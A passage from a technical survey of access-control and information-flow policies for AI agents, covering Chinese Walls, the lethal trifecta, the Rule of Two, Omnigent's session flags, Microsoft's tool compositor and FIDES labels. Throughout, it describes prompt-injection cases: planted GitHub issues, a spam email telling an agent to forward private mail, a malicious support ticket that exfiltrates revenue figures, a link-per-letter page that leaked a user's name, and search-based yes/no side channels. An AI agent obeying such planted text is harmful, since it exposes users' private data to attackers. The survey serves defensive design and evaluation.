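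In the original model, a write must finish before the system grants a read elsewhere, or the result of the write check may be out of date. An agent that issues several tool calls at once would create this problem unless the harness decides on them one at a time. Zhou and Zhang note a similar assumption in Bounded Agents, a system that rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee about combined restrictions holds only if it admits actions one at a time.

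### Whose history counts

The write rule alone would stop the leak in the case of the developer with two repositories, if her harness treated public issues as sanitised information and the private repository as a company dataset. Once the agent had read private code, it couldn't post a public comment. But the rules don't protect integrity, because an agent that has read only a stranger's issue may still write to the private repository. An instruction planted in the issue could therefore damage the code.

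For an agent that serves several clients, a harder question is whether each row of the table *N* should represent a user, the agent as a whole, a session, or a sub-agent (a helper that an agent starts for part of a job). Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session is in effect the read rule with the session as subject and all repositories in a single conflict class.

Suppose a consultancy runs one agent for all its staff. While working for Jane, the agent has read Bank A's files in one session and the oil company's in another. The table shows the outcome of four later requests under each choice. In the session row, a sub-agent's reads count towards the session that started it.

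| Whose record | Jane asks for Bank B in a new session | John, new to banks, asks for Bank B | Jane's Bank A session sends a sub-agent to Bank B | Jane's Bank A session updates Bank A's file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Refused | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Whole agent | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Session | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Each sub-agent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
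| User for reads, session for writes | Refused | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

Keeping one record for the whole agent makes the agent nearly useless, because after serving one bank it can never serve another, no matter who asks. The consultancy would need a separate agent for each client bank. A record this broad makes sense only if the agent retains information from one job to the next.

If the system keeps a separate access record for each session, Jane can learn about both banks by opening two sessions. Brewer and Nash warned against this in 1989, insisting that a subject must be a human being rather than a pair of user and process, since otherwise a user could reach two competitors' data through two programs. Session records may be enough if the firm is worried about planted instructions, because no single context contains both banks' secrets. But they don't stop a consultant from seeing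 both banks' plans, which the firm may have promised its clients to prevent.

Keeping a separate record for each sub-agent is weaker still. Suppose one sub-agent reads about Bank A, another reads about Bank B, and both report their findings to their parent agent. Neither sub-agent has broken the rules, but the parent's context now holds both banks' secrets. The parent could inherit each sub-agent's record along with its report, but the harness would then detect the conflict only after the work was done. It is better to check the request against the parent's record before starting the sub-agent.

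The policy in the last row of the table, which follows Sandhu, refuses the two requests that would bring both banks' information to Jane and permits ordinary work on Bank A. John's request is safe only if nothing from Jane's sessions reaches his. Sandhu required a user who had seen company information elsewhere to start with a label that reflects it. An agent that loads notes from earlier work also needs a starting label that reflects them, because a new session's empty record would not show what the notes contain.

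Law firms already face this problem. They use "ethical walls" to separate lawyers whose clients have conflicting interests, and a court can disqualify a whole firm if a wall fails. *Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026) describes the approach of Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. An agent might fetch 50 documents to review one contract, and some could be misfiled or concern a company with a similar name. Pereyra holds that the breach occurs when the agent reads a document behind a wall, even if the lawyer never sees the result. The agent should therefore skip any document that it can't confirm belongs to the current matter (one piece of work for a client).

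Harvey's remedy is to confine each agent to a single matter. This is stricter than a Chinese Wall, which would let an agent read about a bank and an oil company in the same session. It is also simpler, because the boundary is fixed before the agent starts, so the harness needs no access history to enforce it. The firm still has to check the lawyer's own conflicts, which Pereyra recommends taking from the conflict-checking systems that firms already run.

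Conflict classes may also be too crude for a list of clients, because they imply that if A conflicts with B and B with C, then A conflicts with C. Capozucca and colleagues cite T. Y. Lin, who objected to this assumption in 1989, the year the model appeared. For example, two reviewers can each have a conflict of interest with an author but not with each other. A harness could avoid the problem by storing pairs of conflicting clients instead of classes.

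### What has been tried on agents

Nobody appears to have published a test of the full Brewer-Nash rules on an AI agent. Pereyra reports no measurements of Harvey's walls. Metere (2026) considered the model for *enclawed*, a security framework for personal AI assistants, but chose Bell-LaPadula as the main policy, arguing that Chinese Walls are specific to finance. Metere suggests that users could add Chinese Walls through compartments, which are categories attached to a label. Fixed compartments would have the problem Brewer and Nash described, because somebody would have to assign each agent's clients in advance.

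*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a small test of related policies, with five trials per configuration. An agent with a set of classified files and an email tool was asked to summarise documents and send the summaries. One policy enforced clearance levels. Another let the agent read everything but blocked emails once both untrusted input and sensitive data had entered the agent's context.

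The best evidence on accumulated reading comes from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026). Its benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has no attacker. Instead, a well-meaning employee asks an office agent for something that breaks company policy, and the agent can't see the facts that make it a violation. File names and contents carry no confidentiality marks, and contact details don't show who has left the company. The benchmark has 60 cases that invite a violation, in eight categories, and 60 safe ones.

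Seven of the risky cases concern what accumulates over a session. In one, the user asks the agent to read an overview written for partners, read an internal quarterly report, and then send a summary of both to an outside partner. The user may read both documents, but partners may receive only the overview. Sending the summary breaks the policy because the agent has also read the internal report.

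Wu and Gong tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all older than today's best, and people reviewed all 600 runs. The agents committed violations in 286 of 300 risky runs (95.3%). In the session cases, they did so in 34 of 35. Their instructions were to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised these figures. Adding general policy rules to the instructions cut violations to 40.7% overall, but the rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. An agent can't easily follow a rule against sending internal reports to partners when nothing identifies the report as internal.

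Wu and Gong also built a monitor, Sentinel, which has the missing facts. It adds each document the agent reads to a list for the session, and when the agent tries to send something, it checks whether the recipient may receive every document on the list. Sentinel is not a Chinese Wall, because it never refuses a read. Its check on sending resembles Brewer and Nash's write rule but is less strict. After reading about two companies, an agent could still write to a manager entitled to see both.

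Sentinel blocked 267 of the 304 runs that contained a violation and wrongly flagged five harmless runs. Some of those 304 runs were on cases designed to be safe. A filter that looked only at visible text caught about 40% of violations. Many of Sentinel's misses on the risky cases involved accumulated reading or the protection of important records. In ten runs it asked for clarification, which Wu and Gong counted as a miss.

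The low number of false alarms is little evidence of how the monitor would perform on long jobs. Wu and Gong acknowledge that an agent may read dozens of documents in a long session, and that more complex cases would need a better record than a flat list. They also applied the monitor only to completed runs, so they didn't test whether an agent could still finish its legitimate work after a refusal.

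The monitor also depends heavily on accurate records about people and documents. In a separate analysis, it caught every violation when it had full information. It caught 86.8% on average after Wu and Gong randomly removed a tenth of these records, and 51.6% after they removed half. When they kept all the records but deleted the marks that separate external, team, internal and restricted material, it caught 40%.

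## Rules that forbid a combination of accesses within one session

A Chinese Wall separates the data of particular companies. Many rules now proposed for agents separate kinds of access instead, so nobody has to list which clients compete. An agent may read strangers' text, read secrets or send messages, but may not do all three in one session.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) defines the trifecta as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal the data, because the attacker instructs the agent through the untrusted content and receives the private data through the external channel.

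Outbound channels are easy to overlook. Willison counts any web request as one, including a request to load an image, and even a link that the agent shows the user to click. He lists more than a dozen products where researchers had found such attacks. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound channel, but no vendor can do this for users who combine tools from several suppliers.

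Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting a fresh context should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Because C includes changing state, the rule covers damage as well as theft.

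Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads and answers a user's mail. A spam message tells it to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The designer could let it read only mail from trusted senders (removing A), deny it access to real data (removing B), or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft (restricting C). Each option removes something people want from an email assistant.

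Willison called the Rule of Two the best practical advice available at the time. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had just bypassed 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most with attack success rates above 90%. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of those defences. In August 2026, however, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the company's article on auto mode should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation.

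### What an agent can do and what it has done

Willison and Meta both define the danger by what an agent *can* do, which a harness can check before the agent starts. Let *k*(*t*) be the set of properties that a tool *t* provides, out of untrusted content (*U*), private data (*P*) and sending (*S*). A capability rule refuses to start an agent with tools *t*₁ to *t*ₙ if

*k*(*t*₁) ∪ *k*(*t*₂) ∪ … ∪ *k*(*t*ₙ) = {*U*, *P*, *S*}

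Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates agents, has a check of this kind, described in its *Lethal-trifecta security model*. The check treats any tool missing from its registry as having all three properties, so forgetting to register a tool blocks work instead of creating a security hole. The check needs no access history, and planted text can't influence it because it runs before the agent has read anything.

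However, a capability rule also blocks agents that would never have combined the three. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to look up a software vulnerability online and check whether the company's training pipeline uses the affected library. Such an agent may have access to both model weights and the internet, so the proposed policy would limit internet access for agents that touch the weights. If that means no access at all, the agent can't do the job. It could do the job with little risk of theft by searching the web first and then losing its connection before it opens the pipeline. Meta allows this kind of one-way switch within a session.

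A session rule makes such a switch automatic. The system records what the agent has read and restricts sending only once the record contains a dangerous combination.

### Omnigent's session policy

Databricks has published a session rule for Omnigent, its open-source "meta-harness", which wraps existing harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex and intercepts their tool calls. *Contextual Policies in Omnigent*, by Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues, describes a policy as a function that takes the session's stored state and a new event, such as a tool call or its result. The function returns updates to the state and a decision to allow the event, deny it, change it or ask the user.

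The trifecta policy, which Sinha, Pamulapati and Khawaja, in *Innocent until combined*, describe, needs only two flags. One turns on when the agent reads untrusted content, and the other when it reads private data. Both stay on for the rest of the session. This gives a state machine with four states:

| Flags on | After an untrusted read | After a private read | Attempt to send |
|---|---|---|---|
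| Neither | Untrusted | Private | Allowed |
| Untrusted | Untrusted | Both | Allowed |
| Private | Both | Private | Allowed |
| Both | Both | Both | Denied |

The policy never refuses a read, so an agent with both flags on can keep working as long as it doesn't send anything.

Sinha and colleagues demonstrate the policy on a support agent that can read tickets, read internal documents and send email. An attacker's ticket contains a fake renewal procedure that tells the agent to email the company's quarterly revenue to an outside address. Without the policy, the agent sends the figures, but with it, Omnigent denies the email and the agent reports that the block probably stopped a data theft. When the agent handles a routine password-reset ticket, it reads nothing private and its reply goes out.

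The policy avoids false positives only for work that needs one kind of read, although Databricks presents the password reset under the heading "No false positives". If an honest customer asks about a renewal price that the agent has to look up in an internal document, both flags turn on and the policy blocks the reply. In the attacked session, the policy also blocks the status update that the user had asked the agent to send to the customer. Databricks shows individual runs, not rates, so it is unclear how many ordinary tickets would go unanswered.

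Omnigent is still in alpha. Databricks also offers a managed version, but it supports only built-in policies. Zaharia and colleagues list four of these, and the trifecta policy isn't among them.

### Six orders of the same three steps

An agent that reads untrusted content, reads private data and sends one message can take these three actions in six orders. Omnigent's policy blocks two of those orders.

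| Order | Decision on the send | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted, private, send | Denied | Planted text could have chosen what to read and where to send it |
| Private, untrusted, send | Denied | The secret was already in the context when the planted text arrived |
| Untrusted, send, private | Allowed | The agent had read no secret when it sent the message |
| Private, send, untrusted | Allowed | The agent had read no planted text when it sent the message |
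| Send, untrusted, private | Allowed | The agent had read neither |
| Send, private, untrusted | Allowed | The agent had read neither |

All six orders end with both flags on, so any later send will fail. An agent that knows it will need to send a message should do so early.

A rule can easily catch only one of the two dangerous orders. A rule modelled on the GitHub attack might catch an agent that reads an issue, then private code, and then posts a comment, but miss one that reads the private code first. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets customers write rules about earlier events in a session, and its *Authoring temporal policies* warns that making two actions mutually exclusive takes two rules, because a single rule blocks only one order. *Bounded Agents* (2026) can forbid pairs of actions as well as longer ordered sequences, but a designer who used sequences for the trifecta would have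 to list both dangerous orders. Omnigent's flags avoid the problem because they don't record which read came first.

Two of the allowed orders still carry some risk. An agent that reads private data and then sends a message can leak the data by mistake, as in the example of Priya's sales figures. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) similarly argues that agents with all three capabilities can cause harm while following their task. Another Omnigent policy partly reduces this risk for Google Drive. Once an agent has opened a document marked confidential, it may write only to documents with that mark, so it can't write to an unmarked file even if it created that file a minute earlier.

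When an agent reads untrusted content and then sends a message, an attacker may have written the message. The message can't contain private data that the agent hasn't read, but it could be a phishing email to the user's contacts. The context may also contain secrets from the start, in the user's request or in saved memories. If the harness loads these without a tool call, the private flag stays off unless the policy turns it on at the start of the session.

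### Untrusted input and the power to change things

The Rule of Two came with a diagram that labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but disagreed that combining untrusted input with the power to change state is safe, because an attacker can use that pair to do damage even if the agent has no access to private data. He also noted that making an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

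Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can still write to systems and communicate with them, but only if those systems don't matter to its user's security. For example, it might run in a tightly restricted sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection to the rule, but it makes B and C overlap. Changing a production database counts as C because it changes state, and as B because the database is sensitive. An agent that reads strangers' text and can make any important change therefore has all three properties, so the Rule of Two in effect forbids combining those two abilities.

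Omnigent's trifecta policy uses a narrower definition, since its private flag turns on only when the agent reads something confidential. If an issue made the agent push harmful code to a repository, only one flag would be on, and the policy would allow the push. Databricks suggests separate rules for such cases, and its *Introducing Omnigent* gives the example of requiring human approval for a push after the agent has downloaded a new package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. This resembles Dongol's fence, except that the agent can still act if a person agrees. A similar rule for the support agent would require approval for every reply to a ticket, including password resets.

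### Tools that fit more than one category

In Omnigent, a person assigns tools to the three categories, and the agent can't change the assignments. Otherwise an injection could cause the agent to reclassify the revenue document as public. Many tools belong in several categories, and GitHub's tool server combines all three. An inbox is private, and anyone who knows the address can write to it, so a single read turns on both flags and the agent can no longer reply. The defence in *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) has the same effect with only one flag, because a session that has read the inbox may not send anything.

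Databricks answers that a policy can also inspect a call's arguments. The policy would then treat a page as untrusted only if its address is external. The same method could separate public repositories from private ones. It is less useful for an inbox search, because the search terms don't show who wrote the emails. An Omnigent policy also receives the results and could check the senders, but a trusted colleague may have forwarded a stranger's text.

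An agent can also send data out by reading web pages, because a site can see which of its pages the agent requests. Willison describes an attack, published by Ayush Paul in July 2026, on the tool Claude uses to read web pages. To prevent leaks, Anthropic had limited the tool to addresses that came from the user, from search results or from links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and its text told Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

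A session policy should count a web fetch as both an untrusted read and a send. An agent that had read private data could then open one outside page, but not a second one selected on the basis of the first page's content.

Another weakness is that some tools may not be classified. Bernstein blocks unknown tools, but Omnigent's policy turns on a flag only for tools that somebody has assigned to that flag, so the session's state would not record access to a private data source that nobody had classified.

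Sinha and colleagues recommend treating a sub-agent's instructions as untrusted, since another agent wrote them. The sub-agent then starts with its untrusted-content flag already set, so it can't send anything after reading private data. This is safe, but it blocks more than necessary when the parent has read nothing untrusted. Copying the parent's flags to the sub-agent would be more precise.

On/off flags also don't record how much private data an agent has read. In *Blocking Slow-Burn Attacks*, Sinha and Zaharia instead use a running risk score to stop injections that split a theft into ordinary-looking steps. Each read raises the score, and highly confidential documents raise it more. If the score is above a threshold when the agent tries to send something, the policy intervenes. An agent can therefore still send messages after reading a little private data, but an attacker who wants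 only one low-scoring document can still steal it.

### When a search finds nothing

Omnigent doesn't turn on the private flag when a lookup returns nothing useful. Databricks argues that such a session has never touched private data, but the absence of a document can itself be secret.

Suppose an attacker's ticket asks the agent to search the internal documents for a merger with a named company and then acknowledge the ticket by email. If the search finds nothing, only one flag is on and the attacker receives the acknowledgement. If it finds a document, both flags are on and the policy denies the email. The attacker can therefore tell whether the search found a document by whether the email arrives. Banerjee and Naumann found the same kind of leak in history-based access control.

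One ticket reveals only one yes-or-no answer, but an attacker can file many. With twenty well-chosen questions, the attacker can identify one of about a million possibilities (2²⁰). *AgentCrypt* (2025) describes a related attack, in which someone asks for Alice's salary only if Charlie's meets some condition. Whether the agent answers reveals something about Charlie's salary, even though the agent never states it.

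Databricks does not address this leak. The simplest fix is to set the flag for every attempted private read. The agent in the merger example would then be unable to reply whatever the search found, so the missing email would reveal nothing. But honest customers would also get no reply when a search found nothing.

AWS gives the author of each rule a similar choice. A rule can match requests, which the service records whenever it authorises a call, or responses, which it records only when the tool returns successfully. Matching requests is stricter and also blocks a conflicting action while the first is still running.

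### Combining the policies of a set of tools

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system, the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, that combines a capability rule with a session rule. The paper cites Jiangrong Wu and colleagues, who tested 20 open-source agent applications and found that 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool.

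Each tool has a written policy. It gives the highest level of data that the tool handles (*C*, from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted), whether that data must stay inside the organisation (*φ*, which is 1 if so), the network zones where the tool may run (*Z*), and the longest permitted session (*τ*). It also records whether the tool sends data out, and sets various security controls to allow, restrict or deny. Before a session starts, the compositor calculates one policy for the whole set of tools:

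*C* = max(*C*₁, …, *C*ₙ)  
*φ* = max(*φ*₁, …, *φ*ₙ)  
*Z* = *Z*₁ ∩ … ∩ *Z*ₙ  
*τ* = min(*τ*₁, …, *τ*ₙ)

For each security control, it takes the strictest setting among the tools. It refuses a set of tools that share no network zone. It also refuses any set that includes an outbound tool if *φ* = 1 or *C* is at least Confidential. For Internal data, it refuses outbound tools if a control on data leaving the organisation is set to deny.

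Adding a tool can raise a maximum, lower a minimum or shrink an intersection, but it never loosens the combined policy. A reviewer who has approved one set of tools therefore needs to examine only what a new tool adds. Approving every pair separately is not enough. If three tools have the zones {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, each pair shares a zone, but no zone is common to all three.

The compositor tracks the highest level of data that the agent has read and whether any of it must stay inside. If the agent then tries to send something out against the policy, the compositor ends the whole session. In one walkthrough, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then employees' salaries, and the compositor ends the session when the agent attempts a cloud upload.

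The compositor has no flag for untrusted content, so its run-time check would block three of the six orders, those in which the agent reads protected data before sending. This catches accidental leaks that Omnigent's trifecta policy allows, but it also stops agents that have read no untrusted content.

Schneider and colleagues evaluated the check before the session on a catalogue of 32 tools with 16 different policies. In the default clearance mode, every tool must be approved for the highest level of data in the set. Taint mode drops this requirement but keeps the limits on sending. (Taint is a mark showing that restricted or untrusted data has influenced something.)

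| Combinations | Number | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Pairs of tools, counted in both directions | 992 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These are shares of possible combinations, not of tasks or attacks, and as Schneider and colleagues note, they depend on how the catalogue distributes tools across the levels. The catalogue itself better shows how the rules restrict agents. It includes 22 tools modelled on those of a real coding agent. Coding agents routinely read files, run shell commands and fetch web pages. The catalogue puts file reading at Confidential and shell commands at Restricted, so no agent may have both in clearance mode. Taint mode permits that pair, but neither mode lets an agent that reads files also fetch a web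 page, because fetching counts as outbound.

The same rules would lead the compositor to refuse the combination of tools in every published walkthrough before the session began, because each walkthrough pairs a tool for Confidential data with an outbound tool. The walkthroughs therefore illustrate only the run-time check.

Schneider and colleagues accept overblocking because people can notice it and correct the policy, but can't undo a leak. Each refusal identifies the control that caused it, and operators can divide a job into smaller sets of tools. But the researchers expect tool developers to favour the most permissive policy that lets their tool run, so they want a central security team to set minimum levels. A system that blocks most combinations would put more pressure on that team. The researchers did not test attacks or complete user tasks, so we don't know how much work an agent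 could finish under either mode.

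## Labels that travel with the data

A session policy's flags and data levels describe everything an agent has read with one or two coarse categories, so they can't express a rule that Priya's sales figures may go back to Priya but not to Marco. To enforce that rule, a system has to record who may see each piece of data and attach that record to everything derived from it, which information-flow control does with labels.

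### Denning's lattice

The theory comes from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Denning assigns every object, such as a file or a program variable, to a security class. A flow relation defines which flows are permitted, where *A* → *B* means that information in class *A* may flow into an object of class *B*. A combining operator gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. The system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation forbids.

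These parts must meet several conditions. If *A* may flow to *B* and *B* to *C*, then *A* must be allowed to flow to *C*, because a program could copy the data from *A* to *C* through *B* anyway. A result must be at least as restricted as each of its inputs, or a program could remove the restrictions on a secret number by adding zero to it. And if *A* and *B* may each flow to *C*, then so may their combination. If there are also a finite number of classes, one of which may flow anywhere, the classes form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound. Here, the least upper bound of two classes is the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both.

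In one of Denning's examples, the categories are medical, financial and criminal records, and a class is any set of these categories. Information from a file that combines medical and financial records may flow only into an object marked with at least those two categories.

The lattice lets a harness store an access history as one combined label instead of a list of documents. The combined label may flow to a destination exactly when every document's own label may, so the harness can reach the same decisions as a monitor like Wu and Gong's Sentinel, which checked each document on a list. Reading documents in a different order, or reading one twice, doesn't change the combined label. However, the label doesn't show which document caused a refusal, so a harness that has to explain its refusals still needs the list.

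Some early systems labelled a running program by its history. Denning describes Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, a 1974 design that gave each process the combined class of everything it had read. An agent's context label applies the same idea to all the text the model receives.

### A label with two parts

A label for an agent's data can be a pair (*i*, *R*). The integrity *i* is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and *R* is the set of people who may read the data.

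Papers order such labels differently. Many use "high" for both secret data and trustworthy data, although secrecy calls for more restrictions and trustworthiness for fewer. Let a higher label always be the more restrictive one. Untrusted is then above trusted, and a small set of readers is above a larger set that contains it:

(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊑ (*i*₂, *R*₂) if *R*₂ ⊆ *R*₁, and *i*₁ = *i*₂ or *i*₂ = U

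The lowest label is (T, everyone), for trusted public data. The highest is (U, ∅), for untrusted data that nobody may read. To combine two labels, written ⊔, the system marks the result untrusted if either input is untrusted, and keeps only the readers that both inputs allow:

(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂), where *i* = T only if *i*₁ = *i*₂ = T

Omnigent's trifecta policy is a small example of this. Its four states pair trusted or untrusted with public or private, and each read combines the session's label with the label of the data read. Reader sets are more precise because they distinguish between private documents with different audiences.

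*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) suggests also making integrity labels more precise by replacing T and U with the set of people who could have written the data. When two documents are combined, the new label is the union of their sets of writers, since any of them could have contributed to the result.

### How FIDES labels a tool call

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a Microsoft research system that adds labels to the agent loop. It has two parts: a planner, which chooses the next action, and a planning loop, which carries it out. FIDES can also hide restricted data from the model, but the basic planner puts every tool result into the context. With *ctx* as the context label, it works as follows:

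1. The operator's instructions and the user's request normally have the label (T, everyone), so *ctx* starts there.
2. When a message with label *ℓ* arrives, the planner appends it to the history and sets *ctx* to *ctx* ⊔ *ℓ*.
3. If the message is a request or a tool result, the loop sends the whole history to the model and gives the model's response the label *ctx*.
4. If the response is a tool call, the planner copies the response's label to the call and to each of its arguments.
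5. The loop checks the labelled call against the policy and aborts the run if the check fails.
6. If the check succeeds, the loop runs the tool. The result's label combines the labels of the call, its arguments and all stored data that the tool may have read. Any stored data that the tool may have changed gets the same label.
7. The result arrives as a new message, and the planner returns to step 2.
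8. If the response is an answer instead of a call, the loop gives it to the user with its label.

Every call inherits the context label through step 3, because the harness can't trace which messages influenced it.

Step 6 stops an agent from removing a label by saving text to a file and reading it back. It also closes the leak in how Omnigent treats empty searches. The label depends on what the tool *may* have read, so a search of private documents gets the same label whether or not it finds anything.

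When a call failed the check in Costa and colleagues' tests, the run continued. The planner received a message that the policy had blocked the call, and the agent could try something else.

### Two policies and their combinations

Suppose an agent with the context label (*i*, *R*) proposes a call that sends data to an audience *A*. FIDES has two basic policies for this:

- **Integrity:** allow the call only if *i* = T.
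- **Confidentiality:** allow the call only if *A* ⊆ *R*.

In general, the integrity policy combines the labels of the call and all its arguments, while the confidentiality policy checks the label of the argument being sent. Under the basic planner, all these labels equal the context label, so both policies can test the same pair.

The integrity policy is meant for consequential calls, such as payments, and someone has to decide which tools it covers. Like Dongol's fence, it blocks those tools from the agent's first untrusted read onward. The confidentiality policy limits who can receive data. An injection can still choose a call, but the attacker can make the agent send data only to people who may already read everything in the context.

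A designer can require both policies or accept a call that satisfies either one. These choices differ as follows:

| Context | May the whole audience read the data? | Integrity only | Confidentiality only | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Yes | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted | No | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Untrusted | Yes | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
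| Untrusted | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Microsoft has published an "either" policy for messages to a Teams channel. It allows a message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel has permission to read the content. Otherwise the user must approve the message in a prompt that identifies the people who would gain access.

### Releasing data on purpose

Users sometimes want to share data more widely than its label allows. For example, Alex might want an auditor to see Priya's figures. This kind of authorised release is called declassification, and the danger is that an attacker triggers it.

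In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic study robust declassification, in which attackers can affect neither whether the system releases information nor which information it releases. Suppose a program publishes a secret *z* if a variable *x* is true. This declassification is robust only if the attacker can change neither variable. An attacker who can change *x* controls whether the release happens, and an attacker who can change *z* could copy a different secret into it and have the program publish that one.

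The formal definition treats the program as a text *c* with gaps that the attacker fills with code. Let *c*[*a*] be the program with attack *a* inserted, and let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be two possible contents of memory. The program is robust if, for all memories and all attacks *a* and *a*′,

*c*[*a*] looks the same to the attacker on *M*₁ and *M*₂ ⟹ *c*[*a*′] looks the same to the attacker on *M*₁ and *M*₂

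If an attacker can't distinguish the two memories using one attack, they can't do so using any other attack *a*′. An active attacker therefore learns no more than one who only watches. The definition counts a comparison as a leak only if both runs under *a*′ finish. Myers and colleagues proved that a compile-time check can guarantee this property. The check permits declassification only for trusted data, and only at points in the program that no untrusted data has influenced.

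Under both the "integrity only" and "either" policies, an agent can send data to someone outside its permitted readers only in a trusted context, so both are forms of robust declassification. Microsoft's Teams policy checks only the label of the context in which the model chose the call, not whether the message itself is trusted. This makes no difference under the basic planner, where the message has the same label as the context.

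Costa and colleagues reason that a release from a trusted context can be assumed intentional. This assumption is less safe for an agent than for a program, because a programmer writes each declassification into the code, whereas an agent's model may release data in a way the user never considered. They acknowledge that models misinterpret users even when all the data is trusted. Robust declassification prevents an attacker from causing a leak, but the model can still cause one by mistake.

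Some tasks also need untrusted data to influence a protected action, as when an agent pays an invoice that arrived by email. This requires endorsement, which raises the data's integrity but weakens robustness. Limiting how much data the system endorses does not always make this safe. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release. The answer is only "yes" or "no", but it can cause confidential data to leave the organisation, so the system must also check that the source has the authority to approve the release.

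### The issue and the inbox

In the case of the developer with two repositories, Microsoft labels content from the public repository untrusted and public, and content from the private one trusted and private. If "team" stands for the people with access to the private repository, the context label changes as follows:

| Event | Label of the stored data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer makes her request | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
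| The agent reads the stranger's issue | (U, everyone) | (U, everyone) |
| The agent reads the private code | (T, team) | (U, team) |

The agent then proposes a public comment, whose audience is everyone. The context is untrusted and "everyone" is not a subset of "team", so all four policies block the comment.

The policies differ on ordinary work. After reading only the issue, the agent has the label (U, everyone). The "confidentiality only" and "either" policies let it reply publicly, but the other two would block every reply to a stranger's issue if they treated comments as consequential. After reading only private code, the agent has the label (T, team). The "either" policy then allows a public comment, on the assumption that the developer asked for it. A comment that answers a stranger's question using the developer's private code is still blocked, as the attack is, unless she can approve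 it herself.

In the email case, only Alex and Priya may read Priya's message, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Once the agent has read both, the set of permitted readers is

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The confidentiality policy blocks a reply to Marco because he is not in this set. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the result would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have replied to him without asking.

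The same calculation also blocks a harmless reply. The agent can't answer Priya's question about her own figures, because the answer might contain something from Marco's message and Priya isn't in {Alex} either.

If the company labels mail between colleagues as trusted, the "either" policy lets the agent send Marco the figures. Nobody has attacked the agent, so the declassification is robust, but Marco still sees figures he isn't allowed to see. To prevent this, the company must enforce the confidentiality policy in trusted contexts too.

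### Noninterference

The strongest guarantee that information-flow control aims for is noninterference. For confidentiality, it means that changing the secrets changes nothing an attacker can see. For example, the agent's public comments would be exactly the same if the developer's private repository contained different code.

Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, give a formal definition. Let *s*₁ ~ *s*₂ mean that two inputs contain the same public data, and let ≈ mean that an attacker can't distinguish two results. A program *C* is secure if, for all inputs *s*₁ and *s*₂,

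*s*₁ ~ *s*₂ ⟹ *C*(*s*₁) ≈ *C*(*s*₂)

Pistoia and colleagues proved that their labels ensure noninterference for integrity, which means that untrusted data, including an injection, can't change a trusted result. That result may still be wrong because, as Sabelfeld and Myers point out, a system can damage integrity by computing incorrectly.

Noninterference is hard to enforce while a program runs because it is defined by comparing two runs, and a monitor observes only one. The monitor can easily miss what Denning calls an implicit flow, in which information passes through a program's choice of branch instead of being copied. For example, a variable that stays unchanged can reveal which branch the program took.

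FIDES guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy. This means that if the sequence of actions the agent performed ran on another data store with the same public data but different secrets, its public effects would be the same. Because this sequence is held fixed, the property doesn't cover what an attacker can infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if a tool that triggers a public software build takes no arguments, the confidentiality policy has no argument to check, but the start of a build could still reveal something the agent had read.

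Costa and colleagues chose this property because full noninterference would in effect forbid calling any tool that may write public data after any tool that may read secrets. In their formal treatment, they also assume that the model always gives the same response to the same context. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) drops this assumption and proves a form of noninterference that compares the probabilities of outputs.

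### Wrong labels, bad advice and side channels

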